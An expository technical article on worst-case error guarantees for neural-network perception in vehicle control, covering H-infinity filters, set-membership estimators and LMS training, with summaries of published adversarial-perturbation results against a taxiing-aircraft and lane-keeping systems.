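# Worst-case guarantees for neural-network perception under adversarial and unmodelled inputs

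## What is a worst-case guarantee, and why is it hard to give one for learned perception?

A worst-case guarantee for an estimator is a proof that its error stays below a stated limit for every disturbance in a stated set. Control engineers have had methods for deriving such proofs for decades, but they developed them for sensors with simple physics, such as gyroscopes and range finders, where an engineer can write down how the reading depends on the quantity of interest. Many vehicles and robots now get part of the same information from a neural network that processes camera images. Nobody has a formula for how a photograph of a runway depends on the aircraft's position, and the network itself is a formula with thousands or millions of coefficients set by training. Both facts make it difficult to extend the older guarantees to learned perception.

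### A taxiing aircraft

TaxiNet is an experimental system that Boeing built for a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA to keep an aircraft near the runway centreline as it taxis. A neural network takes each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the runway. A controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested the system in a flight simulator for *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). The problem remains a standard test case and is one of the two benchmarks in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026).

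The *state* is the set of quantities to be estimated, here the sideways position and the heading. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the present one. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) simulates the aircraft rolling at 5 m/s and updates the state every tenth of a second, so a heading that is 2° off moves the aircraft about 1.7 cm sideways per step, or 17 cm per second. The rule also contains a small unknown term for outside forces, worn actuators and errors in the model. A *disturbance* is any unknown signal of this sort, whether it acts on the motion or on the measurement.

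The *measurement* is the image, which Rober and colleagues shrink to 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers. The perception network maps those numbers to an estimate of the state. The *perception error* is the difference between that estimate and the true state.

TaxiNet's controller acts directly on the network's output. Many navigation systems put an estimator between the two, which takes a weighted average of the measurement and a prediction based on the vehicle's dynamics. Suppose the last estimate put the aircraft 1.00 m left of the centreline and its heading implies 1.02 m now, but the network's output for the new image is 1.50 m. The aircraft moves only a couple of centimetres per step, so most of the discrepancy is probably perception error. The new estimate is 1.12 m if the measurement has a weight of 0.2, and 1.40 m if it has a weight of 0.8.

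The Kalman filter is the classic method for choosing that weight. Rudolf Kálmán published it in 1960, and the Apollo navigation computer used it soon after. At each step, the filter predicts the state from the dynamics, calculates how uncertain the prediction is, and gives more weight to the prediction or the measurement, whichever is more certain. If the dynamics are linear, the errors average to zero and the designer knows their variances, no linear estimator has a smaller mean squared error. If the errors are also Gaussian, no estimator does, linear or nonlinear.

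That is a strong result, but it concerns averages and depends on noise statistics that somebody had to supply. For a perception network, those statistics come from data. In *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) used a driving simulator to show that perception error had a different distribution in rain than in the clear weather represented in the training data. They also proved, for linear systems, that a filter can become less sensitive to changes in the measurement noise only by giving up accuracy on the noise it was designed for. The Kalman filter is at the accurate, sensitive end of this trade-off. When the variance of the measurement noise rose from 0.1 to 2.5 in their vehicle simulation, a filter they had deliberately made less accurate kept the vehicle closer to its path than the Kalman filter did.

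### Noise, attack and surprise

Perception error has several sources, and they call for different mathematics.

*Random noise*, such as sensor grain or small vibrations, varies from image to image without regard to its effect on the network, so its effect partly averages out. *Lost in Fog* (2026) reports measurements for a current driving model that takes in camera images and produces a planned path and a written explanation. Each 10-unit increase in the standard deviation of the noise added roughly 0.05 m to the average path error, and the heaviest noise added only 0.30 m. Over the same range, however, the share of planned paths that shifted by more than 5 m rose from 18.8% to 70.6%, so the average error concealed most of what matters for safety, even with no attacker present.

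An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to the input that someone chooses because it does harm. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, describes adversarial examples as inputs that stay close to the original by some measure of distance but change the model's prediction to one the attacker chose. In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) tested a network that predicts a steering angle from a road image. When they added a perturbation too faint for a person to notice, the prediction went from 0.1°, which is straight on, to 21°, which is a sharp turn.

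That example needs some caution, because the attackers chose it, had full access to the network's coefficients and worked on recorded images, so no vehicle moved. Networks also differ in how much an attack affects them. When Zhang and colleagues built a single fixed pattern to add to every frame of a drive, the mean steering error was 29.2° for one network, 25.6° for another and only 3.54° for a third. But the effect does carry over to a moving vehicle, at least in simulation. Rober and colleagues steered the taxiing aircraft off a runway that extends 10 m to either side of the centreline by altering each pixel of its image by at most 0.021, choosing the alteration afresh at each step. An attacker can also succeed without tampering with the camera's images. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) simulated a car under OpenPilot,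 an open-source driver-assistance system, and found that a printed patch that looked like dirt on the road moved the car 0.8 to 1.2 m sideways, enough to leave the lane.

An *unmodelled input* is a scene that the designer's data and assumptions left out, not the product of chance or malice. Fremont and colleagues ran TaxiNet more than 4,000 times with random daylight hours, weather and starting positions, some as far as 8 m off the centreline. The aircraft got within 1.5 m of the line in ten seconds and stayed there in only 55.2% of the runs, and it left the runway altogether in 9.1%. The network performed badly in the dim light of early morning. Where a crossing runway hid the painted markings, the aircraft veered off completely. On cloudless afternoons performance varied irregularly because the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture, and the irregularity disappeared when shadows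 were switched off in the simulator. When the researchers repeated the failed runs with the true position in place of the network's output, the aircraft met the requirement every time, so all the failures were due to perception error rather than the controller.

Where an input falls in this scheme depends as much on the designer's choices as on physics. Rain is an unmodelled input for a network and a filter built on clear-weather data. Once the training set and the noise statistics include rainy images, rain is mostly another kind of noise.

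### How large is a disturbance?

A guarantee about "every small change" needs a measure of size, and the choice of measure matters. Suppose a camera has four pixels, and a change adds 2 to the brightness of the first and third and subtracts 2 from the second and fourth. We can write this change as the list (2, −2, 2, −2).

The *ℓ2 norm* squares the entries, adds them up and takes the square root, which here gives √(4 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 4. The *ℓ∞ norm* is the largest entry, ignoring signs, which here is 2. The change (0, 0, 4, 0), which brightens one pixel by 4 and leaves the other three alone, also has an ℓ2 norm of 4, but its ℓ∞ norm is 4 instead of 2. A limit of 2 in the ℓ∞ norm allows the faint change spread over the whole picture but not the single bright spot, while a limit of 4 in the ℓ2 norm allows both. Most of the work on image attacks uses the ℓ∞ norm and writes the limit as ε.

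The same four-pixel example suggests why an attack moves the output so much more than noise of equal size. If the network is a weighted sum with weights 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, the change (2, −2, 2, −2) matches the signs of the weights, so each pixel contributes +1 and the output moves by 4. If the signs of the change are random, the contributions tend to cancel, and the output typically moves by 2. With weights of equal size, the ratio between these movements grows as the square root of the number of pixels, so the matched change moves the output about 11 times as much as the random one for 128 pixels, and 1,000 times as much for a million. Real networks are not weighted sums, but they often behave nearly like one for small changes to the input.

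Both norms also apply to signals over time, with one entry per time step instead of one per pixel. An error of 0.1 m that lasts for 100 steps has an ℓ2 norm of 1, and so does an error of 1 m in a single step. The difference between these errors matters greatly when checking whether a wheel ever left the runway. The H∞ filter, the best-known worst-case estimator, limits the ratio of the ℓ2 norm of the estimation error to that of the disturbance, so its guarantee applies to a whole run and only indirectly to any single moment.

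### The form of a guarantee

Write x for the true state, x̂ for the estimate and D for a set of disturbances. A worst-case guarantee then has the form

for every disturbance d in D, the size of x̂ − x is at most b.

A worst-case guarantee includes no probabilities. Its statement has three parts to check, and a weakness in any of them can make a correct proof useless.

A worst-case guarantee covers only the inputs in a chosen set D. If D is the set of images within ε of the original at every pixel, almost any network will look safe when ε is small enough. For aircraft that use a camera to land, *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) instead defines D by physically plausible transformations of the image, each controlled by a few parameters with fixed limits.

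The bound b must be small enough to be useful. A proof that the sideways error never exceeds 20 m is of no use on a runway 20 m wide. If the method of proof is loose, b can also be far larger than any error that actually occurs.

*The assumptions about the system* cover the dynamics, the sensor, and how well the network performs on undisturbed images. They are the easiest part to overlook because papers often state them in the set-up, far from the theorem.

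One can read the form as a game with two players. The designer moves first and picks an estimator. The other player, by custom called nature, looks at the estimator and picks the disturbance in D that makes the error largest. The designer, anticipating this, wants the estimator whose largest error is smallest:

choose the estimator that minimises the maximum, over all d in D, of the size of x̂ − x.

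This is the minimax problem, and its solution can differ from the one that minimises average error. Suppose one estimator gives the network's output a lot of weight and errs by 0.1 m on ordinary images but by 3 m on the worst image in D. Another gives more weight to the prediction and errs by 0.4 m on ordinary images and 0.9 m on the worst one. If the worst image turns up one time in a hundred, the average errors are about 0.13 m and 0.41 m, so the first estimator is better on average. The second is the minimax choice because its worst-case error is smaller, regardless of how often the worst image turns up.

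Treating nature as an opponent is a way of reasoning that doesn't require a real enemy. A bound that holds against the most damaging member of D also holds against every other member, whether it came from an attacker, a gust of wind or bad luck. The order of moves gives nature full knowledge of the estimator, as in what security researchers call a white-box attack. Vassilev and colleagues concede that this is a strong assumption about the attacker, but defend it as the way to test a system against worst-case adversaries. Control theorists apply the same interpretation to steering as well as estimation. In the analysis that Rober and colleagues build on, disturbances push the vehicle towards the unsafe region while the control input works against them.

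### What learned perception does to the three parts

GUARDIAN illustrates the difficulty well because Rober and colleagues state their conditions openly. It is a safety filter, a component that overrides a steering command when the command could lead to an unsafe state. The set D contains every change of at most ε per pixel and small disturbances to the motion. The guarantee is that an aircraft that starts in a safe state always remains in one, rather than that the estimation error stays within a limit. To establish this, software computes limits on the network's output over all the images the camera might actually have recorded, given the one that arrived.

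Software can prove bounds on a trained network's output when each pixel stays within a given range. These certified bounds are one of the real advances of the past decade, but each proof covers only one network and one set of inputs. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs like those in cryptography, and that most defences in use are empirical, adopted because they have withstood the attacks tried so far.

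A bound on the network's output limits how far the output can move when the pixels change, but it does not establish that the original output was right. For that, Rober and colleagues assume a fixed limit on the perception error for undisturbed images, to be determined by calibration after training. A range finder's error limit follows from the physics of the instrument, but a perception network's comes from comparing its outputs with true positions on a collection of images, which can only contain scenes that somebody thought to record or render. If TaxiNet's calibration images had all been taken in the morning, the measured limit would no longer have held at two in the afternoon, when the shadow came into the frame. The aircraft could then have left the runway even though every step of the proof was valid.

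## How does a worst-case estimator bound its error without knowing the noise?

The H∞ filter does not need the noise variances that a Kalman filter requires, or any other noise statistics. It uses only a limit γ on the worst-case gain from disturbance to error, which guarantees a small error whenever the disturbance is small, without assuming how large the disturbance will be. A set-membership estimator instead assumes a limit on the disturbance at each step and returns a set that must contain the state. Both methods are mathematically simplest for linear systems.

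### The guarantee as one inequality

Take the system

x(k+1) = F x(k) + w(k)

y(k) = H x(k) + v(k)

where x(k) is the state at step k, y(k) is the measurement, w(k) is the disturbance to the motion and v(k) is the disturbance to the measurement. If y is the output of a perception network, v is the perception error. The designer knows the matrices F and H. (The matrix H has nothing to do with the name H∞, which comes from a space of functions named after the mathematician G. H. Hardy.) A further matrix L picks out the parts of the state that matter, such as the sideways position but not the heading.

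The energy of the estimation error over a run is

E = Σ |L(x(k) − x̂(k))|²

and the energy of the disturbance is

D = (x(0) − x̂(0))ᵀ P₀⁻¹ (x(0) − x̂(0)) + Σ w(k)ᵀ Q⁻¹ w(k) + Σ v(k)ᵀ R⁻¹ v(k).

The three terms in D are the error in the initial estimate, the disturbance to the motion and the disturbance to the measurement. P₀, Q and R convert these to a common scale. When w is a single number, for example, wᵀQ⁻¹w is w²/Q. Likewise, if R is 4, a measurement error of 2 m counts as one unit of energy. The designer chooses Q and R as weights, whereas in a Kalman filter they are variances that have to be measured.

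The H∞ filter keeps the cost

J = E − γ²D

at or below zero for every disturbance. That is the whole guarantee, because J ≤ 0 means E ≤ γ²D, and so the ratio √(E/D) never exceeds γ. Without D in the cost, nature could make the error as large as it liked just by making the noise large. Simon (2001), in *From Here to Infinity*, calls the opponent Murphy, after Murphy's law, and explains that putting the noise energy into the measure stops Murphy from winning by brute force.

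When the estimator is linear, the largest value of J in this game is either zero or infinity. Multiplying every disturbance by 10 multiplies both E and D by 100, so if any disturbance makes J positive, scaling it up makes J arbitrarily large. If none does, the largest value is zero, which occurs when there is no disturbance. The designer picks a γ, checks which case holds, and tries a smaller γ if the largest value is zero.

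Simon traces the H∞ filter to Mike Grimble in 1987 and its mathematics to George Zames in 1981. Banavar and Speyer (1991), in *A Linear-Quadratic Game Approach to Estimation and Smoothing*, treated estimation as a game in which the noise and the initial state are chosen to worsen the estimate. They assumed only that the noise and initial state had finite energy, and found that the best estimator is linear. Shaked and Theodor wrote a tutorial on H∞ estimation in 1992, and Başar and Bernhard's 1995 book treated filtering as one of a family of minimax design problems. Shen and Deng (1997), in *Game Theory Approach to Discrete Filter Design*, gave a full derivation for discrete-time systems. Their γ, like Simon's, is 1/γ² in the notation used here, so a larger value in their formulas means a tighter error bound.

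### Deriving the filter

Shen and Deng solve the game with Lagrange multipliers. *Robust Filtering for Deterministic Systems with Implicit Outputs* (Aguiar and Hespanha, 2008) uses dynamic programming, which makes it easier to see where each term comes from.

Many histories of disturbances fit the measurements received so far. For each possible present state x, V(x) is the smallest value of γ²D − E among those histories that end in x, where D is the disturbance energy and E is the error energy accumulated so far. The guarantee holds as long as V is never negative.

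At the start no errors have accumulated, so V(x) = γ²(x − x̂)ᵀP₀⁻¹(x − x̂). This is a bowl with its lowest point at the initial estimate, where V = 0. V stays quadratic at every later step, but its centre x̂ and matrix P change.

When the measurement y arrives, the balance changes in two ways. A state x that disagrees with the measurement requires a nonzero v, which costs nature γ²(y − Hx)ᵀR⁻¹(y − Hx). Nature also collects the error |L(x − x̂)|². The new bowl has the curvature, apart from a factor γ²,

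S = P⁻¹ − γ⁻²LᵀL + HᵀR⁻¹H.

The measurement makes the bowl steeper, and the error that nature collects makes it flatter. The lowest point moves from x̂ to x̂ + S⁻¹HᵀR⁻¹(y − Hx̂). Then the system moves, F carries the bowl along, and the unknown w widens it. Putting these steps together gives the filter:

K = F S⁻¹HᵀR⁻¹

x̂(k+1) = F x̂(k) + K (y(k) − H x̂(k))

P(k+1) = F S⁻¹Fᵀ + Q.

The recursion works only while the bowl is a bowl. The predictor has to commit to x̂(k) before y(k) arrives, and nature can then set v(k) to zero, so that the measurement agrees with the true state and costs nothing. The measurement term gives no protection in that case, and the remaining matrix

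P⁻¹ − γ⁻²LᵀL

must be positive definite, which means that the bowl curves upwards in every direction. If it curves downwards in some direction, nature can push the state that way and collect more than it pays, without limit. If the matrix is positive definite at every step, the height of the lowest point never falls. It starts at zero, so V is never negative and the guarantee follows.

An estimator that may use y(k) before estimating step k needs P⁻¹ − γ⁻²LᵀL + HᵀR⁻¹H to be positive definite. This condition is easier to meet because it includes the measurement term, HᵀR⁻¹H. The open-source Python library pytcl tests the condition at every update. When the test fails, the code adjusts the matrix until it is positive definite and flags the result as infeasible, but still returns an estimate that can look plausible even though its error bound is not guaranteed.

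The recursion differs from the Kalman filter only in the term −γ⁻²LᵀL, which shrinks to zero as γ grows, with Q and R taking the places of the two noise variances. One can read this term as an extra measurement of Lx with variance −γ². No sensor has a negative variance, but Hassibi, Sayed and Kailath (1996), in *Linear estimation in Krein spaces. Part II. Applications*, showed that linear estimation theory still works in spaces where squared lengths can be negative, and that H∞ filtering is a special case. Because of this term, the H∞ filter's estimate of the state depends on L, which picks out the part of the state the designer cares about, while the Kalman filter's estimate does not.

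The hybrid estimator in *Min-max Kalman filtering* (Yaesh and Shaked, 2004) treats the measurement noise as random and only the other disturbance as adversarial. The opposite division would be more useful for a perception network, since the measurement's statistics are the ones in doubt.

### A filter small enough to check by hand

Let the state be one number, such as a sideways position that drifts, and let all the weights be 1:

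x(k+1) = x(k) + w(k), y(k) = x(k) + v(k).

A predictor with a fixed gain K computes x̂(k+1) = x̂(k) + K(y(k) − x̂(k)), and its error e = x − x̂ follows

e(k+1) = (1 − K) e(k) + w(k) − K v(k).

For K between 0 and 1, a steady disturbance does the most damage, because disturbances that change sign partly cancel in the error. If w stays at a and v stays at −b, the error settles at (a + Kb)/K. The ratio of the squared error to a² + b² is largest when b = Ka, where it equals 1 + 1/K². If w and v are independent random noise, each with variance 1, the mean squared error is (1 + K²)/(K(2 − K)).

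| Gain K | Squared worst-case gain | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12.1 | 2.14 |
| 0.618 (Kalman) | 3.62 | 1.62 |
| 0.95 | 2.11 | 1.91 |
| 1 (H∞) | 2 | 2 |

The Kalman filter also has a finite worst-case gain, and *Worst-case Prediction Performance Analysis of the Kalman Filter* (2016) derives bounds of this kind for it. In the example, the H∞ filter has a 45% lower squared worst-case gain than the Kalman filter but a 24% higher mean squared error.

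The value 2 has a short proof. With K = 1 the prediction is simply the last measurement, x̂(k+1) = x(k) + v(k), so the error is w(k) − v(k). Since

2(w² + v²) − (w − v)² = (w + v)² ≥ 0,

the squared error at each step is at most twice the energy of the disturbances that caused it. Summing over the run gives E ≤ 2D. The two sides are equal when v = −w.

No other predictor, linear or nonlinear, can do better. Suppose the initial estimate is 0 and the true state goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. The motion disturbances are then 1, 2, 4 and 8. Let the first four measurement disturbances be −1, −2, −4 and −8, so that the first four measurements are all 0. The fifth measurement arrives after the last prediction, so it has no effect. Reversing every sign in this run produces the same measurements, so a predictor must give the same predictions in both runs. In at least one of them, its error energy is therefore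 at least 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341. The disturbance energy is 85 for the motion, 85 for the measurements and 1 for the initial error, for a total of 171. The ratio of error energy to disturbance energy is then at least 1.994, and longer runs bring this bound arbitrarily close to 2.

The general recursion gives the same result. With γ² = 2 it settles at P = 2 and K = 1, and the condition P⁻¹ − γ⁻² > 0 becomes 0 > 0, which is false, so the theory can approach γ² = 2 but not reach it. If the designer asks only for γ² = 3, the recursion gives K = 0.82, whose squared worst-case gain is 2.48.

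Although the minimax filter is more cautious than the Kalman filter, it gives more weight to the sensor. A low gain averages out measurement noise, but it also makes the effect of an unexpected movement last longer, so a worst-case sequence of movements can build up a larger error. K = 1 remains the best choice for any weights Q and R, because the squared worst-case gain is R + Q/K², which is smallest there. The strict minimax predictor therefore uses the latest measurement as its estimate, even if the designer considers the motion very predictable and the sensor very poor.

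No gain can remove a steady measurement error. If the network's output is 0.4 m too far left at every step, every filter of this form ends up with the same error, so the designer may as well use the full gain and respond quickly to real movement. Sayyarrodsari, How and colleagues (2001), in *Estimation-Based Synthesis of H-Optimal Adaptive FIR Filters for Filtered-LMS Problems*, found the same thing in a noise-cancelling problem where the estimator may use the current measurement. Setting the estimate equal to the measurement guarantees a gain of at most 1, and under a condition on the input signal nothing achieves less. Al Makdah and colleagues addressed a different problem, making a filter less sensitive to changes in measurement noise. In the scalar example, a change in the variance of the measurement noise changes the mean squared error by K/(2 − K) times as much, so that kind of robustness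 calls for a lower gain.

Setting γ to its smallest feasible value can also greatly increase the mean squared error. Let Q = 0.01 and R = 1, so that the motion is much more predictable than the sensor. The Kalman gain is then 0.095, with a mean squared error of 0.105 and a squared worst-case gain of 2.1. At K = 1, the squared worst-case gain falls to 1.01, but the mean squared error rises to 1.01, almost ten times the Kalman value. At K = 0.3, the squared worst-case gain is 1.11 and the mean squared error is 0.20. This intermediate gain achieves most of the reduction in worst-case gain with a much smaller increase in mean squared error, which is a good reason to set γ somewhat above its minimum.

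Sabag and Hassibi (2021), in *Regret-Optimal Filtering for Prediction and Estimation*, seek a more principled compromise. They compare the filter with a clairvoyant estimator that has the whole recording, including future measurements, and minimise the largest gap between the two error energies per unit of disturbance energy. The clairvoyant estimator also does badly on disturbances that no estimator could have handled, so the filter gives up less accuracy guarding against them. In the scalar example with unit weights, the best fixed gain by this criterion is about 0.95. Their own filter is more elaborate, with three times as many internal states as the system, and in their simulations it came close to both the best average and the best worst-case performance. *Minimal regret state estimation of time-varying systems* (2022) extends the idea to systems whose dynamics change over time.

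Simon compared the H∞ and Kalman filters by simulating a vehicle with a velocity sensor and giving the Kalman filter wrong noise statistics: the acceleration noise was twice as large as the filter assumed, and the measurement noise was uniform within ±1 ft/s instead of Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 ft/s. The H∞ filter had clearly smaller position errors in the plotted run, but Simon says the Kalman filter sometimes does better when the simulation is rerun with new random noise. He adds that the Kalman filter generally performs better and needs less tuning. Shen and Deng report that their H∞ filter tracked an oscillator better even when the Kalman filter had the right statistics. The Kalman filter then has the smallest mean squared error by construction, so the H∞ filter can do better in a single run but not on average. More convincingly, they found that the H∞ filter's error spectrum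 had lower peaks when they varied the oscillator's frequency and damping.

Varying those parameters tests the estimator with a wrong model. The basic derivation does not cover this case because it assumes F is known. *Minimax Adaptive Estimation for Finite Sets of Linear Systems* (2021) partly covers it by also taking the worst case over which of several candidate models is true.

### What an energy bound leaves open

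Suppose the scalar filter has γ² = 2, the motion is undisturbed and the initial estimate is exact. The perception error is 0.4 m at each of 100 steps, which take ten seconds at the taxiing aircraft's rate of ten steps per second. The disturbance energy is 100 × 0.16 = 16, so the error energy is at most 2 × 16 = 32. The bound allows all of that error energy to fall in a single step, so it limits the peak error only to √32, or 5.7 m, while the aircraft was supposed to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. After 400 steps the limit is 11.3 m, and it keeps growing as long as the perception error persists.

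With K = 1, the actual error stays at 0.4 m, so only the guarantee is loose. This problem is worse with perception errors than with the errors of many other sensors, because a shadow or a worn marking can shift the output in the same direction for a long time.

One remedy is to give old errors and disturbances less weight. Aguiar and Hespanha multiply them by a factor that decays exponentially with age, and prove that the error at each time is then at most a decaying fraction of the initial error plus constants times the largest disturbances so far. *Reinforcement Solver for H-infinity Filter with Bounded Noise* (2020) limits the size of the noise in the game instead of its energy. The cost function is then no longer quadratic, and the simple recursion no longer applies.

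For the scalar filter, a per-step bound follows directly from the error equation. If |w| never exceeds W and |v| never exceeds V, then |e| eventually stays within W/K + V. With W = 0.02 m and V = 0.4 m, this bound is 0.42 m for K = 1 and 0.43 m for the Kalman gain, so the two filters are almost equal by this measure. But the designer has to supply W and V, which the H∞ guarantee did not need.

### Tracking a set instead of a point

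Set-membership estimation keeps every state that the model, the measurements and those limits allow, so it doesn't need to pick a single estimate and bound its error afterwards. The method goes back to Schweppe in 1968 and to Bertsekas and Rhodes in 1971. Holzinger and Althoff (2026) review its modern forms in *A Comparison of Set-Based Observers for Nonlinear Systems* and have implemented a representative selection in CORA, an open-source toolbox.

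At each step, the estimator first predicts by moving every state in the set according to the dynamics and adding every allowed disturbance. It then corrects by discarding the states that the new measurement rules out. Suppose the aircraft's sideways position lies between −0.30 and 0.30 m, with W and V as before. The prediction widens this interval to between −0.32 and 0.32 m. If the network's output is 0.50 m, the true position must be between 0.10 and 0.90 m, so the correction leaves the interval from 0.10 to 0.32 m. The measurement narrows the interval's width from 0.64 m to 0.22 m despite its large error. After any correction, the interval is at most 2V, or 0.8 m, wide, however long the run lasts.

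A set-membership estimator is brittle in a way that the H∞ filter is not, because a single error above the assumed limit can exclude the true position from the set. Suppose the true position is 0 and the network's output is 0.70 m, when the assumed error limit is 0.40 m. The measurement allows positions from 0.30 to 1.10, and its intersection with the prediction runs from 0.30 to 0.32. The set is now 2 cm wide and does not contain the aircraft. If the next output is exactly right, it allows positions from −0.40 to 0.40, which overlap the prediction, so the estimator does not detect the error. The set becomes empty only when a later measurement does not overlap the prediction, which proves that an assumption has failed but not which one or when. Under the H∞ guarantee, by contrast, a perception error twice as large as expected at most doubles the permitted estimation error.

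With more than one state variable the sets acquire shapes, and the choice of shape decides how much accuracy is lost.

An *interval* in several dimensions is a box with sides parallel to the axes. It takes little memory but cannot represent a relation between variables, such as "if the aircraft is further left, its nose also points further left". Suppose a system's state rotates by 45° at each step with no disturbance, and its possible states initially fill a square box. After one step, the smallest box that encloses the rotated square has twice its area. Each later step rotates the previous box and encloses it in a new one, which doubles the area again. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the computed box has 256 times its area.

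An *ellipsoid* is the set of x with (x − a)ᵀP⁻¹(x − a) ≤ 1, where a is the centre and P describes the shape. It can tilt, so it handles rotation exactly, and the memory needed to store it does not grow with the number of steps. However, the sum or intersection of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so the estimator has to enclose the result in a new one at every prediction and correction.

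A *zonotope* is the set of points c + Gξ, where c is the centre and each entry of ξ lies between −1 and 1, so each column of G contributes a line segment. It remains exactly a zonotope under linear motion and added disturbances, but each disturbance adds columns to G. With two state variables and two disturbance directions, 100 steps add 200 columns, so the software regularly replaces the zonotope with a slightly larger one that has fewer columns. Intersecting a zonotope with the set of states consistent with a measurement generally gives a shape that is not a zonotope and has to be enclosed in one. *Constrained zonotopes* add linear equations on ξ and can represent these intersections exactly, but their matrices grow even faster.

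Some methods avoid intersection by passing the entire set through a filter equation with a chosen gain, which in the scalar example gives the bound W/K + V again. All the enclosures contain the true state as long as the assumptions hold. The only error they introduce is extra size, but this carries into the next prediction, and too much of it can make the bound too loose to be useful, even though it is still correct.

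### Nonlinear measurements

Most of the algebra above assumes linear measurements, but camera measurements are nonlinear. For example, when a vehicle is x metres to one side of a landmark 10 m ahead, the angle to the landmark is arctan(x/10).

For the H∞ filter, V is no longer quadratic, so a centre and a matrix can't describe it, and the designer has to compute its value at every possible state. Aguiar and Hespanha point out that this generally means solving a partial differential equation of Hamilton–Jacobi type, driven by the incoming measurements. The same is true of the *minimum-energy estimator*, an older, related method due to Mortensen and Hijab, which picks the state that explains the measurements with the smallest total disturbance. Such equations become impractical to solve beyond a few state variables.

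Some camera measurements have enough structure to avoid this. In a simple camera model, a point at sideways offset X and depth Z appears at image coordinate s = X/Z. This is nonlinear in the unknowns X and Z, but once s is measured, sZ = X is linear in them. Aguiar and Hespanha use this rearrangement to derive a closed-form filter for the position and attitude of a vehicle with a camera and inertial sensors. The guarantee is then stated in terms of the disturbance in the rearranged equation, where the same error in s produces a larger disturbance if the point is further away. The method also needs known landmark coordinates and a correct match between each landmark and its image. A network that works from raw pixels provides no equation of this kind to rearrange.

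Engineers usually handle this with the extended H∞ filter, which replaces the measurement function with its tangent at the current estimate and runs the linear recursion. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) uses one. If the estimate is x̂ = 0 and the vehicle is really at 5 m, a perfect sensor gives 0.464 radians, which the tangent converts to 4.64 m. The tangent causes this 0.36 m error, which is not included in D and depends on how wrong the estimate already was. Unless the designer bounds this error separately and counts it as part of the disturbance, the inequality E ≤ γ²D holds only for the tangent model, not for the camera.

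Set-membership methods can handle nonlinear measurements and still guarantee their bounds, because they only need to find a set that contains the result. The standard technique takes the value at the centre of the set and adds the range of slopes multiplied by the range of distances from the centre. For positions within 5 m of the centreline, the slope of arctan(x/10) lies between 0.08 and 0.1 per metre, so the angle is guaranteed to be within ±0.5 radians. This bound is slightly wider than the true range of ±0.464 radians. Measurements that fit several separate regions are a greater problem. If a sensor gave the distance to the centreline but not the side, a reading of 1 ± 0.1 m would allow two strips, each 0.2 m wide, but a single interval containing both would also include the gap between them and be 2.2 m wide. Holzinger and Althoff restrict their comparison to linear measurements, though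 they say that many of the methods extend further.

In practice, most designers avoid the camera's nonlinearity by treating the network's output as a direct measurement of position, y = x + v, so both kinds of estimator run unchanged. The term v then includes all the errors caused by the lens, the scene and the network. Worst-case theory handles this better than the Kalman filter does, because its proof holds even if v depends on the position, the light or anything else. However, v must still be small for the bound to keep the estimation error small. If the network is stuck at zero, it outputs "on the centreline" wherever the aircraft goes, so v = −x and the measurements are exactly those of the doubling run. The H∞ inequality remains true as the aircraft drifts away, because the disturbance energy grows along with the error.

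## Does minimax theory make a trained network robust?

Training a network is an estimation problem. The unknowns are the network's coefficients, called weights, and each training example gives one noisy measurement of them. In *LMS is H∞ optimal* (1993), Hassibi, Sayed and Kailath proved that one of the oldest training rules is an H∞ filter for this problem and has the smallest possible worst-case gain. They then extended part of the result to backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks. These guarantees limit the harm that bad training data can do. An attacker on the runway instead changes the input of a network that has already been trained. Defending against that attacker means solving a different game, which nobody knows how to solve exactly for large networks.

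### The least-mean-squares rule

Take the simplest possible network, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Write u(k) for the list of inputs in the kth training example and θ for the ideal weights. The target, which is the output that the example asks for, is

t(k) = u(k)ᵀθ + v(k)

where v(k) is the error in the target, including any misfit of the linear model. The least-mean-squares (LMS) rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960, starts from a guess θ̂(0) and corrects it after each example in proportion to the mismatch:

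θ̂(k) = θ̂(k−1) + μ u(k) (t(k) − u(k)ᵀθ̂(k−1)).

The number μ is the learning rate. Engineers long regarded LMS as a cheap approximation to least squares, as its name suggests. Let e(k) = u(k)ᵀ(θ − θ̂(k−1)) be the prediction error just before the update. The guarantee is that

Σ e(k)² ≤ |θ − θ̂(0)|²/μ + Σ v(k)²,

so the energy of the prediction errors never exceeds the energy of the disturbances, and the worst-case gain is at most 1. It requires μ|u(k)|² to be less than 1 for every example. For an image of 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, |u|² can reach 10,000, so μ has to be below 0.0001.

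The journal version, *H∞ optimality of the LMS algorithm* (1996), includes a proof that needs only school algebra. Let a = e + v be the mismatch that the rule corrects. The update changes |θ − θ̂|²/μ by −2ea + μ|u|²a². Because μ|u|² is less than 1, this change is at most a² − 2ea = v² − e². The squared prediction error e² is therefore at most the squared target error v² at that step plus the reduction in |θ − θ̂|²/μ. Summing over the steps gives the inequality.

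The rule also follows from the H∞ recursion. The state is now the constant θ, and the target measures the quantity to be estimated. With γ = 1 and unit measurement weight, the term −γ⁻²LᵀL cancels the measurement term HᵀR⁻¹H, so P stays at its initial value μI and the filter's gain is μu(k).

No other rule can guarantee a gain below 1, by the same sign-reversal argument as for the scalar filter. Suppose the initial guess is zero and the target errors cancel the true outputs, so that every target is zero whether the ideal weights are θ or −θ. In at least one of these cases the error energy is at least S = Σ(u(k)ᵀθ)², while the disturbance energy is S + |θ|²/μ. With a single weight of 1, inputs of 1 and μ = 0.5, the ratio of error energy to disturbance energy after 100 examples is at least 100/102, and it approaches 1 as the run gets longer. The argument holds only if the total energy of the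 inputs grows without limit, which Hassibi and colleagues call "exciting" inputs.

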